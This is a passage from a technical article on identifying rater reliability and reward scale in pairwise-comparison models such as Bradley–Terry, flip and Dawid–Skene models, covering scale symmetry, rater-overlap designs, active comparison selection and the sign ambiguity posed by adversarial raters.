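Xu and colleagues interpret β more carefully, as discrimination relative to the ranking the model has learned rather than as a measure of correctness.

### Comparing separate fits

The unit of β depends on the raters, the items or the prior, so a rater's β can change from one fit to the next even if the rater's behavior does not. If a worker's β falls from 1.2 to 0.8 between two months, a platform cannot conclude that the worker has become careless, because better colleagues may have joined or the items may have become more alike.

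Even fits to the same comparisons can use different units. Xu and colleagues report scores for five language models on MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives GPT-4 a score of 0.83 and LLaMA-13B a score of −1.27, whereas their own model gives 0.73 and −1.12. Dividing all five Bradley–Terry scores by 1.14 reproduces their model's scores to within 0.02, so the two fits agree almost perfectly about the relative sizes of the gaps.

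The same issue affects comparisons of precision. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, Xu and colleagues find that confidence intervals are on average 0.264 wide in their model and 0.278 wide in the ordinary one, and they count the 5% reduction as a gain in information. But the scores of the twenty chatbots span a range of 1.31 in their model and 1.93 in the ordinary one, so the average interval covers 20% of the range in their model and 14% in the ordinary one. The raw widths therefore don't show which model is more precise. The percentages don't either, because the ordinary model ignores differences between judges, which may make its intervals too narrow.

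*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about the shift. It fits separate ratings for each evaluator and each set of contestants, with one reference rating set to zero in each fit, so ratings from different fits cannot simply be subtracted. Its ratings are in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, which is another choice of scale. A gap of 1 in log-odds corresponds to 174 Elo points.

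An analyst can compare two fits using quantities that do not depend on the reward's scale, such as the ratio between the β values of two raters who appear in both. If the ratio differs between the fits, one rater's reliability has changed relative to the other's.

### When the missing scale matters

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the ranking of the items. The unknown scale also does not affect predictions for a rater and items in the same fit, even for a pair the rater has never judged, because these predictions depend only on the product of β and the reward gap. Comparisons of average rewards do not depend on the scale either. If the reward of item b is above the midpoint between those of a and c, it exceeds the expected reward of a fair coin toss between a and c in any unit.

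The probability that a rater prefers i to j depends on the rater's β as well as the rewards. Putting only the reported rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability for a hypothetical rater with β = 1 in the chosen unit. For neighbouring items in the table, the same data give 88% with A fixed at 1, 73% with the average log β at zero, and 77% with unit root-mean-square. To predict a new rater's choices, the analyst has to assume something about that rater's β or collect some of their answers.

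The scale also matters whenever an application trades reward against another quantity. Suppose the better of two neighbouring items costs more to produce, and the designer counts the extra cost as 1.5 units of reward. With A fixed at 1, the gap in reward is 2, so the better item is worth the extra cost. With the average log β fixed at zero, the gap is only 1, so the better item is not worth it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually involves such a trade, because training subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model drifts too far from its starting point. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty. In practice, developers tune the penalty by experiment, which compensates for the arbitrary unit as long as the unit stays the same.

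Information from outside the comparisons can fix the scale. A single pair with a known reward gap is enough, since a rater's β is the log-odds of their preference on that pair divided by the gap. A gold pair does not help, because only the order of its two items is known.

Money can also serve as the unit of reward. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies people who compare allocations that come with payments. In its model, a payment adds directly to the value of an option, so the person's β multiplies a dollar amount that the planner knows. Suppose someone prefers i to j at log-odds of 0.6, and adding $2 to i raises the log-odds to 1.4. The increase of 0.8 for $2 gives a β of 0.4 per dollar, so the original gap in value is 0.6/0.4, or $1.50. This identifies the level of β even for a single person. Comparing people's reliability this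 way assumes that a dollar is worth the same to each of them.

In other problems, a restriction on the reward itself sets the unit. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a person's choices by a weighted sum of several reward measures and a temperature. Multiplying all the weights and the temperature by the same number does not change the predicted choices, so the paper requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. If the coefficients estimated from the choices are 3 and 1 for two measures, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the temperature is 0.25. This works because the values of the measures are known and vary independently enough across the comparisons. Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, jointly estimates one decision-maker's utility function and the scale of the noise in their answers, which is meaningful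 only relative to the unit of the utility function.

### Flips: the evidence lies in the curvature

In the flip model, the rater's factor stands outside the curve that gives the margin:

2p − 1 = (2η_k − 1) tanh((r_i − r_j)/2).

Doubling every gap nearly doubles the small values of tanh but hardly changes those already close to 1. No adjustment of η_k can undo this change for all pairs at once, so the exact scale symmetry no longer holds.

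An approximate symmetry remains among items of similar quality. For small x, tanh x is close to x, and so

p ≈ 1/2 + (2η_k − 1)(r_i − r_j)/4.

Here the rater and the gap enter only as a product, as in the temperature model. The approximation overstates the margin by 2% at a gap of 0.5 and by 8% at a gap of 1. A rater with η = 0.9 chooses the better item 59.8% of the time when the gap is 0.5, and a rater who never flips does so 59.9% of the time when the gap is 0.4. The same difficulty arises in the model of Aczel and colleagues, where raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with probability q and choose at random otherwise. This is a flip model with η = (1 + q)/2, so for small gaps only the product of q and the gap can be estimated.

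Reliability and reward scale can be separated because they affect the shape of the curve relating reward gap to preference probability differently. Consider one rater with η = 0.9 and three items x, y and z, whose rewards fall by 1 from x to y and by 1 from y to z. The rater prefers x to y and y to z with probability 0.685 each, and x to z with probability 0.805. An analyst who assumes no flips adds the log-odds of the first two pairs, 0.776 each, and predicts 0.825 for x over z. The true value is lower because flips cap the probability at 0.9, which reduces the probability for the outer pair more than for the inner pairs.

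With exact probabilities, this shortfall determines η. Write M₁ and M₂ for the margins of the two neighbouring pairs and M₃ for that of the outer pair. The formula for the tanh of a sum gives

(2η − 1)² = M₁M₂M₃ / (M₁ + M₂ − M₃).

The margins in the example are 0.3697, 0.3697 and 0.6093. The right side is 0.64, so 2η − 1 is 0.8 and η is 0.9 if the rater is not adversarial. One rater and three items are therefore enough to identify the flip probability and both gaps, whereas β cannot be identified in the temperature model.

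However, the denominator is a small difference between larger numbers, so the result is very sensitive to error. If the estimate for the outer pair is one percentage point too high, the formula gives an η of 0.94 instead of 0.90. Even if the analyst knows the other two probabilities exactly, the gap between 0.805 and 0.825 reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,500 comparisons of the outer pair. If all three probabilities must be estimated from data, each pair needs about 3,300 comparisons, or 10,000 in total. Even then, the chance of observing a difference of two standard errors in a particular data set is only about one half.

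The number of comparisons needed depends greatly on the spacing of the items. The last column of the next table shows how many comparisons of the outer pair are needed for a difference of two standard errors, again assuming the other probabilities are known.

| Gap between neighbours | Neighbouring pairs | Outer pair, η = 0.9 | Outer pair, predicted without flips | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
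| 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.685 | 0.689 | 58,000 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.805 | 0.825 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 0.886 | 0.944 | 120 |
| 3 | 0.862 | 0.898 | 0.975 | 60 |

Flip probabilities are weakly identified when the items are close in quality and much better identified when some pairs are easy. When the gaps are very small, halving them multiplies the required sample by about 64, because the shortfall shrinks with the cube of the gap.

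Few raters judge enough pairs for an analyst to estimate the curvature from one rater's comparisons alone. In one data set that Shejole and colleagues use, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces is older, making 250,249 comparisons, or about 61 each. Because the raters share the same rewards, the analyst can combine their evidence. Even small gaps are enough to estimate the ratios between the raters' factors, so the curvature is needed only to determine the common scale. The total number of comparisons across easy and hard pairs therefore matters more for the scale than the number per rater.

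### The result depends on the assumed curve

The calculation so far attributes the whole shortfall in the outer pair to flips. That is correct only if, without flips, the rater's choices would follow the logistic curve exactly. With a different curve, the same two neighbouring probabilities of 0.685 would imply a different probability for the outer pair.

| Curve, with no flips | Predicted probability for the outer pair |
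|---|---|
| Cauchy | 0.793 |
| Laplace | 0.801 |
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 0.825 |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 0.832 |

The flip rater's 0.805 lies between the Laplace and logistic predictions, so a curve between those two fits all three probabilities without any flips. Jin and colleagues allow a wide class of noise in the rater's impressions, including exponential noise, which produces the Laplace curve, and gamma noise. Changing the shape parameter of gamma noise moves it continuously from exponential toward normal and moves the prediction from 0.801 toward 0.832, so some value of the parameter gives exactly 0.805. The same answers could therefore come from a rater who reports one in ten outcomes backwards or from an honest rater with slightly different noise.

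Easy pairs help here too. A rater who still errs 10% of the time when the difference is obvious probably has lapses of attention, because under most noise curves such errors would have disappeared. But the Cauchy curve approaches 1 so slowly that it can look as if it has a ceiling below 1 over a considerable range. No finite set of reward gaps can rule out every noise curve without flips.

Inattention to particular pairs is another explanation. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people whose attention varies from pair to pair, so that each pair's log-odds have their own multiplier. In the example, the log-odds of the outer pair are 1.416, while those of the neighbouring pairs add up to 1.552. A rater who never flips but is 9% less attentive to the outer pair would produce these numbers. The paper shows that a Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce a set of log-odds exactly only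 if they sum to zero around every cycle of pairs, and that uneven attention generally breaks this condition. Flips also break it, so a violation doesn't reveal its cause. The paper also finds that, without further restrictions, a continuum of combinations of reward, attention and default preferences explains the same choices.

Comparisons between raters hold up better. If two raters judge the same pair, both margins contain the same curve factor, whatever the curve is, and it cancels in their ratio:

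(2p_k − 1)/(2p_l − 1) = (2η_k − 1)/(2η_l − 1).

Suppose a second rater with η = 0.7 judges x and y and prefers x 59.2% of the time. The first rater's margin is 0.370 and the second's is 0.185, so the first rater's factor is twice the second's. This conclusion assumes a flip model but not a logistic curve.

The β ratios of the temperature model, by contrast, depend on the choice of curve. For the two raters with probabilities of 88.1% and 62.2%, the logistic curve gives a ratio of 4.0, the normal curve 3.8 and the Cauchy curve 6.3. The ratio that Yamagata and colleagues identify therefore depends on the logistic form of their model. This dependence vanishes only for nearly tied pairs, because any smooth curve with a positive slope at zero is almost straight there. Those are also the pairs whose margins take the most comparisons to measure.

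The flip model also limits the levels, not just the ratios, because η is a probability. No curve factor can exceed 1, so a reliable rater's η is at least as high as their highest probability of choosing the better item. For the first rater, that probability is 0.805, so η is between 0.805 and 1. The second rater's reliability factor is half as large, so their η is between 0.652 and 0.75. The true values of 0.9 and 0.7 lie inside these ranges, and one much easier pair would narrow both ranges.

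## How much must raters overlap, and how can the overlap be arranged?

Xu and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine everything in the temperature model except the shift and the scale, but only for a design in which every rater compares every pair. Their 45 language models and 18 judges form 17,820 combinations of a pair and a judge. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026), which models human and automatic raters together, likewise assumes that every combination of models, prompt and rater has some chance of appearing in the data. Crowd workers compare only a small fraction of the pairs. In the reading-difficulty data of Chen and colleagues, 491 documents form 120,295 pairs, and each of the 624 workers made about 20 comparisons.

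Much less overlap is enough, though the amount depends on the model. The temperature model only requires raters to have items in common, whereas the pairwise Dawid–Skene model requires them to judge the same pairs.

### Counting equations in the temperature model

Suppose that the data have revealed the exact choice probabilities for every pair that each rater compared, and that no rater's β is zero. Let ℓ_kij stand for the log-odds with which rater k prefers i to j. The model sets ℓ_kij equal to β_k(r_i − r_j), a product of unknowns. Dividing by β_k removes the product:

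r_i − r_j = (1/β_k) · ℓ_kij.

Since ℓ_kij is known, this equation is linear in the rewards and in the reciprocals 1/β_k. A design with n items and m raters therefore gives a system of linear equations in n + m unknowns.

The comparisons identify the rewards and β values up to shift and scale if and only if the system has rank n + m − 2, where the rank is the number of independent equations. The rank cannot be higher, because shifting or rescaling a solution always gives another solution. If the rank equals n + m − 2, there are no other solutions. If it is lower, the unknowns can also move in at least one further direction without violating any equation. A small step in that direction keeps every 1/β_k nonzero and with the same sign, so it gives different rewards and β values that produce exactly the same choice probabilities.

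Some comparisons add no independent equation. If a rater has compared x with y and y with z, the log-odds of x over z are the sum of the other two, and the equation for x and z follows. A rater thus contributes at most one independent equation for each edge that closes no cycle in the rater's own comparison graph. Someone whose graph connects ten items contributes nine, whether they compared nine pairs or all 45. Summing over the raters gives a count that every workable design must meet:

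total number of independent comparisons ≥ n + m − 2.

With one rater, the minimum is n − 1 comparisons, the fewest that can connect n items, which agrees with the connectedness condition of Fang and colleagues. Each additional rater raises the minimum by one because it adds one unknown β. For the 45 models and 18 judges, the minimum is 61 comparisons, compared with 17,820 if every judge compared every pair. A statistical model that also lets the judges' preferences differ requires more. The main results of *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* assume that each judge's comparisons connect all the items on their own, which here would take at least 18 × 44 = 792 comparisons.

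The count is of distinct comparisons, not judgements. A thousand judgements of one pair by one rater give a more precise ℓ_kij but still only one equation.

### Completing the three-item example

The example in which pooling ranked a above c has three items and two raters, so it needs three independent comparisons. It has only two:

- r_a − r_o = 2 · (1/β) for the careful rater
- r_c − r_o = 0.4 · (1/β) for the careless rater

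If the careless rater also compares a with o, the log-odds are 0.2, because that rater's β is 0.2 and the true gap is 1. The careful rater's log-odds for the same pair are 2, so the careful rater's β is ten times the careless rater's. The careless rater's log-odds are 0.4 for c over o and 0.2 for a over o, so c is twice as far from o as a is, in the same direction. If both β values are positive, c is the best item, and the pooled answer no longer fits the data.

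Three other comparisons would also complete the system. They all give the same ratio of 10 and the same order, but they need very different numbers of judgements for c's lead over a to reach twice its standard error, as the last column of the table shows.

| Added comparison | Log-odds | Judgements needed to place c above a |
|---|---|---|
| Careless rater, a and o | 0.2 | 820 each of a–o and c–o |
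| Careless rater, c and a | 0.2 | 400 |
| Careful rater, c and o | 4 | 66 each of c–o and a–o |
| Careful rater, c and a | 2 | 10 |

The best choice is to ask the careful rater about the two items whose order is in doubt, but an analyst can do this only after learning which rater is careful.

### Two shared items link two raters

In the last row of the table, the raters have no pair in common. The careful rater has compared a with o and c with a, and the careless rater has compared only c with o. They are linked because the careful rater has also compared c with o indirectly, through a.

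If a rater's comparison graph is connected, adding log-odds along its paths gives β_k·r_i for every item they have judged, up to an additive constant. Each rater therefore has a private scale with its own zero and unit, like Celsius or Fahrenheit. The freezing point of water (0 and 32) and its boiling point (100 and 212) are together enough to convert any temperature between those two scales, but either point alone is not.

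One shared item aligns the zeros of two raters' scales but leaves the ratio of their units unknown. Suppose rater A prefers p to s at log-odds of 2, rater B prefers t to s at log-odds of 1, and s is the only item they share. If the raters have equal reliability β, p is better than t. If B's β is a quarter of A's, t is twice as far above s as p is. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, however many other items each rater judges alone. If B also prefers p to s at log-odds of 0.5, p becomes a second shared item, which shows that A's β is 4 times B's and that t is better than p.

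Two raters with connected graphs are therefore linked in scale if they share two items with different rewards. If the shared items have equal rewards, both raters' log-odds for them are zero, so their ratio is undefined. Testing organisations similarly put different exams on one scale by including some of the same questions in each.

Two raters' comparisons can connect the same two items without the raters judging any of the same pairs. Suppose A prefers x to u and u to y, each with log-odds of 1, while B prefers x to v with log-odds of 0.3 and v to y with log-odds of 0.2. Adding the log-odds puts x 2 above y on A's scale and 0.5 above y on B's, so A's β is four times B's. Item u lies halfway from x down to y and v lies 60% of the way down, so u is better than v, although nobody has compared them.

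For two connected raters, the shared-items rule agrees with the count. With one shared item, the design is one comparison short, and with two it has exactly enough. In larger designs, meeting the count does not guarantee identification, because extra comparisons among some raters cannot make up for a shortage among others. Suppose raters A and B each connect items a, b and c, and rater C connects c, d and e. This gives six comparisons, the number required for five items and three raters. However, A and B have one more than they need between them, while C shares only item c with the others, so C's scale remains free and the rank is five.

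Raters can also be linked when no two of them share more than one item. Suppose four raters have connected graphs, and each pair of raters shares one item, with a different item for each pair. Each rater has an unknown unit and an unknown zero, which makes eight unknowns. Each shared item gives one equation, because both raters must assign it the same reward. The six equations are independent for almost all values of the rewards, and they then leave two degrees of freedom, the overall shift and scale. Three raters arranged in the same way have six unknowns and only three equations, so their scales stay unlinked.

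Each rater's own comparisons don't have to form a connected graph. Once other raters have fixed the rewards up to scale, a new rater's β follows from a single comparison of two items with different rewards. This helps with crowd data such as the reading-difficulty data, which need at least 491 + 624 − 2 = 1,113 independent comparisons and contain 12,728. If each worker's pairs were drawn at random, two typical workers would share about three documents but have only about a 1 in 290 chance of sharing a pair. The temperature model can use the shared documents even if the workers share no pair. Models that predict rewards from item features need even less overlap, and *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) shows that some remain identifiable on a disconnected graph.

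The derivation divides by β, so it excludes spammers, whose β is zero. Their log-odds are zero on every pair and carry no information about the rewards, so an analyst has to leave both them and their comparisons out of the count. Log-odds of zero on a single pair are not enough to identify a spammer, because a careful rater also has log-odds of zero when two items are equally good. If another rater clearly prefers one of those items, however, the first rater is a spammer.

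In the flip model, a cycle does supply new information, because margins do not add along a path. The scale is also identifiable, so there are n − 1 gaps and m flip probabilities to estimate, and the design needs at least n + m − 1 distinct combinations of a rater and a pair. Two raters who share only one item can be linked if each has also compared three items in a cycle. But this link depends entirely on the curvature of the logistic function, which takes many comparisons to measure.

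### Shared pairs in the Dawid–Skene model

The basic pairwise Dawid–Skene model treats every pair separately, so raters must judge the same pairs. Each rater usually gives only one answer per pair. One rater's answers are then compatible with any accuracy, because the hidden correct answers could match all of them, half of them or none. Accuracy therefore has to be estimated from how often raters agree.

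Let the rater's skill be the factor s_k = 2q_k − 1, where q_k is the accuracy. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they err independently, their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement is

[q_k q_l + (1 − q_k)(1 − q_l)] − [q_k(1 − q_l) + (1 − q_k)q_l] = s_k s_l.

The hidden answers drop out, but only the product of the two raters' skills remains. For example, raters A, B and C with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 have skills of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.

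| Raters | Agree | Disagree | Product of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 58% | 42% | 0.16 |
| B and C | 56% | 44% | 0.12 |

An analyst who sees only the agreement rates can recover the skills. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third cancels B and C:

s_A² = (s_A s_B)(s_A s_C)/(s_B s_C) = 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64.

A's skill is therefore 0.8, if it is positive. Dividing 0.48 and 0.16 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C.

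The calculation is sensitive to weak raters because the product for B and C is in the denominator and close to zero. If all three raters judge the same 1,000 pairs, the estimate of A's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.05. Replacing C with a second rater of accuracy 0.8 reduces it to about 0.017. Giving all three raters the same pairs is also better than giving every two raters a separate batch. With the original raters, three separate batches of 1,000 pairs require 6,000 judgements instead of 3,000, but the standard error rises from about 0.05 to about 0.07.

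With just A and B, the data determine only the product s_A s_B = 0.48. Accuracies of 90% for A and 80% for B would produce this value, but so would 98% and 75%, or 80% and 90%. More shared pairs would make the estimate of the product more precise but would not separate its factors. Asking one rater the same question again would help if their errors were independent each time, because how often they agreed with their earlier answers would then give an estimate of s_k². But people who remember their earlier answers will tend to repeat their mistakes, so this method is unreliable.

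Four raters can fail as well. Suppose that A, B, C and D form a ring, in which A shares pairs with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, but A and C share none and neither do B and D. There are four products and four unknown skills. Even so, the following two sets of accuracies give the same agreement rates everywhere:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible accuracies | 90% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
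| Equally possible | 70% | 90% | 65% | 70% |

The second row halves the skills of A and C and doubles those of B and D. Each rater shares pairs only with raters whose skill changes in the opposite direction, so the product of their skills stays the same. If A and C also judged some of the same pairs, they would agree 74% of the time under the first set of accuracies and 56% under the second.

### Why the cycle must be odd

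*Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2018) gives a general theorem that covers these cases. It considers raters who give yes-or-no answers to tasks, such as comparing two items, and uses a graph in which an edge joins two raters who have tasks in common. In the limiting version, an edge requires infinitely many common tasks, so the analyst knows the product of the two raters' skills exactly. The skills are identifiable if and only if this limiting graph is connected and has an odd cycle, the smallest of which is a triangle.

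The proof extends the three-rater calculation. In a ring of five, multiplying the products for A and B, C and D, and E and A, then dividing by the products for B and C and for D and E, again leaves s_A². In a ring with an even number of raters, every skill cancels, so no square remains. Once one skill is known, dividing a product that contains it by that skill gives a neighbour's skill, and because the raters are connected, repeating this step gives every rater's skill. No task needs three answers, because A and B can share some tasks, B and C others, and A and C still others.

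If a connected graph has no odd cycle, its raters split into two groups, and each rater shares tasks only with raters in the other group. A company can create such a graph by accident if it gives every pair to one expert and one crowd worker. The skills then can't be identified, however many experts, workers or pairs there are. Having two of the experts and one crowd worker all judge the same set of pairs solves the problem by creating a triangle.

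Reversing the sign of every skill leaves all the products unchanged, so agreement alone can show the size of each skill and which raters are on the same side, but not which side is right. A fuller version of the work, *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion* by Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2019), makes it a separate condition of the theorem that the skill vectors allowed by assumption do not include both a vector and its exact reverse. Assuming that the skills sum to more than zero satisfies this condition. For the convergence of their algorithm, they make the stronger assumption that every skill is positive.

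The proof also has to exclude spammers, because it divides by products of skills and a spammer's skill is zero. If C in the triangle is a spammer, the products are 0.48, 0 and 0, and the data cannot show whether A or B is better. The odd cycle must therefore consist of raters with nonzero skill, and the graph must stay connected without the spammers. Ma and colleagues recommend discarding raters whose answers are close to random, since their votes would have almost no weight anyway.

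A graph can meet the conditions and still be a poor design. Ma and colleagues give an upper bound on the error in the estimated skills that is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the signless Laplacian. For a connected graph, this eigenvalue is zero exactly when there is no odd cycle, so the bound grows as the graph comes closer to having none. With 11 raters and equal weights, the eigenvalue is 9 if every pair of raters shares tasks and 0.08 if the raters form a ring.

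Overlap can be small in practice. One data set has 164 workers and 800 questions, with about 10 answers per question. Two workers share an average of only 2.7 questions across all possible pairs. That is far too few to estimate the product of their skills, so the analyst has to combine weak evidence from the whole graph.

### A common block of clear pairs

The simplest way to guarantee overlap is to give every rater the same small block of pairs. In the temperature model, this block links all the scales directly if its items differ in reward. In the Dawid–Skene model, it gives every two raters comparisons in common, so any three raters form a triangle.

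*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which studies language models as judges, argues that disagreement between a judge and human raters is most informative when the gap between the items is large. On close pairs, the Bradley–Terry model predicts frequent disagreement even among good raters. Ordinary agreement rates weight all pairs equally, so they give too much influence to close pairs, which reveal the least about the judge.

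The next table shows how many judgements of a pair with a known gap it takes to estimate the temperature model's β with a standard error of 10%.

| Rater's log-odds on the pair | Chooses the better item | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 240 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 350 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1,100 |

A pair is most informative about a rater's β when the rater judges it correctly about nine times in ten. Very easy pairs are less useful, because raters with quite different β values all get them right. The ideal reward gap is 1.2 for a rater with β = 2 and 12 for one with β = 0.2, so a block for a mixed crowd should contain pairs with a range of gaps. For estimating flips, however, a larger gap is always better.

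To build the block, the analyst must know roughly which pairs are clear. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a pair as gold if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% of them agree. This requires a pilot study with many answers per pair, and the rule can fail if most of its raters share a misunderstanding.

The block also uses up much of the budget. If each of the 624 workers in the reading-difficulty study had judged a block of ten pairs, that would have taken 6,240 judgements, about half of the total. Those judgements would have provided very little information about the documents outside the block. Even with ideal pairs, ten answers would leave a standard error of nearly 50% on a worker's β.

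### Chained blocks

Raters can also judge different blocks of items, with each block overlapping the next. For example, if ten raters each judge 20 items and each rater shares two items with the next, together they cover 182 items. If each rater makes 19 comparisons that connect all 20 of their items, the total is 190, exactly the n + m − 2 that the temperature model requires. The two items in each shared pair should differ clearly in reward, because the ratio of two small log-odds is very imprecise.

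A chain covers many items with little overlap between raters, but errors accumulate along it. If each link gives the ratio of neighbouring β values with an independent error of 10%, the ratio between the first rater and the tenth has an error of about 30%. A design with only the minimum number of comparisons also leaves none for checking the model, since some set of rewards and β values will fit any log-odds the raters produce. If the tenth rater also judges two of the first rater's items, the chain becomes a ring. This shortens the longest route between raters and provides a check, because the ratios around the ring should multiply to 1.

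In the Dawid–Skene model, neighbouring raters in the chain must share pairs, and an open chain has no cycles. Closing the chain into a ring works only if the number of raters is odd. It is safer to assign some pairs to three raters each, which creates triangles.

### Choosing the next comparison from earlier answers

Common and chained blocks fix the overlap in advance. Crowd-BT, the flip model of Chen and colleagues, comes with a method of active selection that decides after every answer which pair to ask about next and which rater to ask. It describes the current knowledge of each reward by a normal distribution and of each rater's η by a beta distribution, a standard family for probabilities. For each combination of two items and a rater, the program calculates how much either possible answer would change these distributions. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which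 is zero if a distribution stays the same and grows as it moves. Weighting the two answers by their predicted probabilities gives the score

expected change in the two rewards + γ × expected change in the rater's η.

At each step, the program selects the comparison with the highest score, collects a worker's judgment on it and updates the distributions with an approximate formula, until the budget runs out. With 491 documents and 624 workers, each step requires scoring about 75 million combinations of a document pair and a worker, though the calculation can run in parallel.

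The exploration weight γ sets how much learning about raters counts in the score relative to learning about items. At γ = 0, learning about raters adds nothing to the score, and at γ = 1, the score is the ordinary expected gain in information. A higher γ raises the scores of pairs whose order is already fairly certain, because an answer to such a pair tests the rater. The method then builds up something like a common block without a separate pilot. In simulations with a mixed crowd, accuracy at γ = 0 rose quickly and then fell, because the program kept sending pairs to bad raters it had not detected. At γ = 30, accuracy rose slowly because too many early questions went to testing raters. When nearly all the simulated raters were good, γ = 0 or 1 worked best.

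When there are no gold pairs, Chen and colleagues advise a γ of 5 for small budgets and 10 for large ones. The analyst can also start with a high value and halve it after each quarter of the budget. After the test on the reading-difficulty data, they advise a wider range of 1 to 10.

In that test, the highest accuracy any method reached with all 12,728 comparisons was 0.6843. Accuracy here is the share of document pairs with different grade levels that the ranking orders correctly. The next table shows how many comparisons each strategy needed to reach a given fraction of 0.6843.

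| Fraction of best accuracy | γ = 0 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 850 | 2,150 |
| 95% | 700 | 850 | 2,450 | 5,350 |
| 98% | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 | 7,250 |

The headline result, 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the comparisons, comes from the 400 comparisons at γ = 0, so it isn't evidence that testing the raters helps. The workers in this study were mostly reliable, and exploration helped only at the 98% level, where γ = 5 needed fewer comparisons than γ = 0. The 3% also overstates the saving from active selection, because random choice reached the same accuracy with 17% of the comparisons, so active selection needed about a fifth as many. 90% of the best accuracy is 0.616, and a random order would score 0.5, so the first 400 comparisons achieved only about 63% of the possible improvement over chance.

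Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016), in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, keep the flip model but call this selection rule a simple heuristic without a well-defined objective. Their own method picks the pair and worker with the largest expected improvement in Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, so testing a rater is useful only for its effect on the ranking. They describe the same conflict over the budget, since repeated answers about one pair help expose unreliable workers but each costs as much as an answer about a new pair. Presumably more of the money should go to close pairs, whose order is hardest to determine, but clear pairs are better for testing raters.

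Neither selection rule checks the rank condition or looks for odd cycles. Both start from priors, so they produce an estimate even for a rater whose answers do not yet overlap with anyone else's, and that estimate depends heavily on the prior. In one of the simulations by Chen and colleagues, the prior had a mean η of 0.91, so an untested spammer would have counted as a very good rater.

Both methods also assume that the platform can call on any worker at any time, but Ma and colleagues describe the availability of crowd workers as arbitrary and uncontrolled. A platform that cannot choose the worker can still calculate the scores for whichever worker is present and choose the pair.

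## How can reliable raters be told from adversarial ones?

Suppose nine raters nearly always prefer x to y and a tenth nearly always prefers y to x. Either x is better and the tenth rater is adversarial, or y is better and the other nine are. Both explanations fit the comparisons equally well. Most people would choose the first, but only because of what they believe about raters. The ambiguity remains no matter how many of the same pairs the raters compare.

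### The reflection symmetry

In the temperature model, reversing the sign of every reward and every β gives the log-odds

(−β_k)((−r_i) − (−r_j)) = β_k(r_i − r_j),

which are the original ones. In the flip model, 1 − η_k takes the place of −β_k. With rewards −r and parameters 1 − η_k, the probability that rater k prefers i to j is

(1 − η_k) σ(r_j − r_i) + η_k σ(r_i − r_j).

These are the two terms of the original formula in the opposite order. In the pairwise Dawid–Skene model, the reflection swaps the hidden answer to every pair and replaces each accuracy q_k with 1 − q_k. The answer that was correct is now incorrect, but rater k still gives it with probability q_k. In all three models, the rater factor and the pair factor both change sign, so their product stays the same.

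More data cannot distinguish a solution from its reflection, because both assign the same probability to every possible data set. The comparisons do determine the ratio of two linked raters' β values, and the sign of that ratio shows whether the two values have the same sign. A linked group of raters therefore needs only one more yes-or-no fact, such as whether a particular rater's β is positive. If two such groups have just one item in common, either group can be reflected around that item without the other, so each group needs its own fact.

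The usual corrections for sparse data do not help choose between the two solutions. Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item to Crowd-BT that wins as often as it loses, so it favours neither solution. Shejole and colleagues use a normal prior on β that is centred on zero, so it gives β and −β the same density.

### Assumptions that fix the sign

Analysts usually assume that the raters are mostly reliable, which can mean that more than half of them are better than chance. Ma and colleagues instead assume that the skills 2q_k − 1 sum to more than zero, which gives accurate raters more weight.

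A prior centred on reliability is a softer form of the same assumption. If each β has a normal prior with a positive mean μ and standard deviation s, the log prior probability of a solution exceeds that of its reflection by

(2μ/s²) Σ β_k.

The prior therefore favours whichever of the two has the positive sum of β values. With a beta prior on η that leans toward reliability, the rule instead uses the sum of the log-odds log(η_k/(1 − η_k)), which gives extreme raters even more weight. The next table applies both rules to three crowds, each with one adversary who is right only 10% of the time. A negative sum means the rule selects the reversed ranking.

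| Raters' accuracies | Better than chance | Sum of skills | Sum of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 60%, one at 10% | 2 of 3 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Five at 60%, one at 10% | 5 of 6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Six at 60%, one at 10% | 6 of 7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An accurate adversary can thus outweigh several mediocre honest raters.

An algorithm's starting values can also contain the assumption. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with η = 1 for every rater and estimating the rewards first, if the average rater is better than a spammer. Jin and colleagues start with β = 1 for everyone and acknowledge that this assumes a trustworthy majority. The assumption holds in their simulation with adversaries, where three of the nine raters reverse their answers. When all raters start out equal, the first estimate of the rewards is fitted to their pooled answers, so it favors the side that most of the answers support,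 and raters who answer more often have more influence on it.

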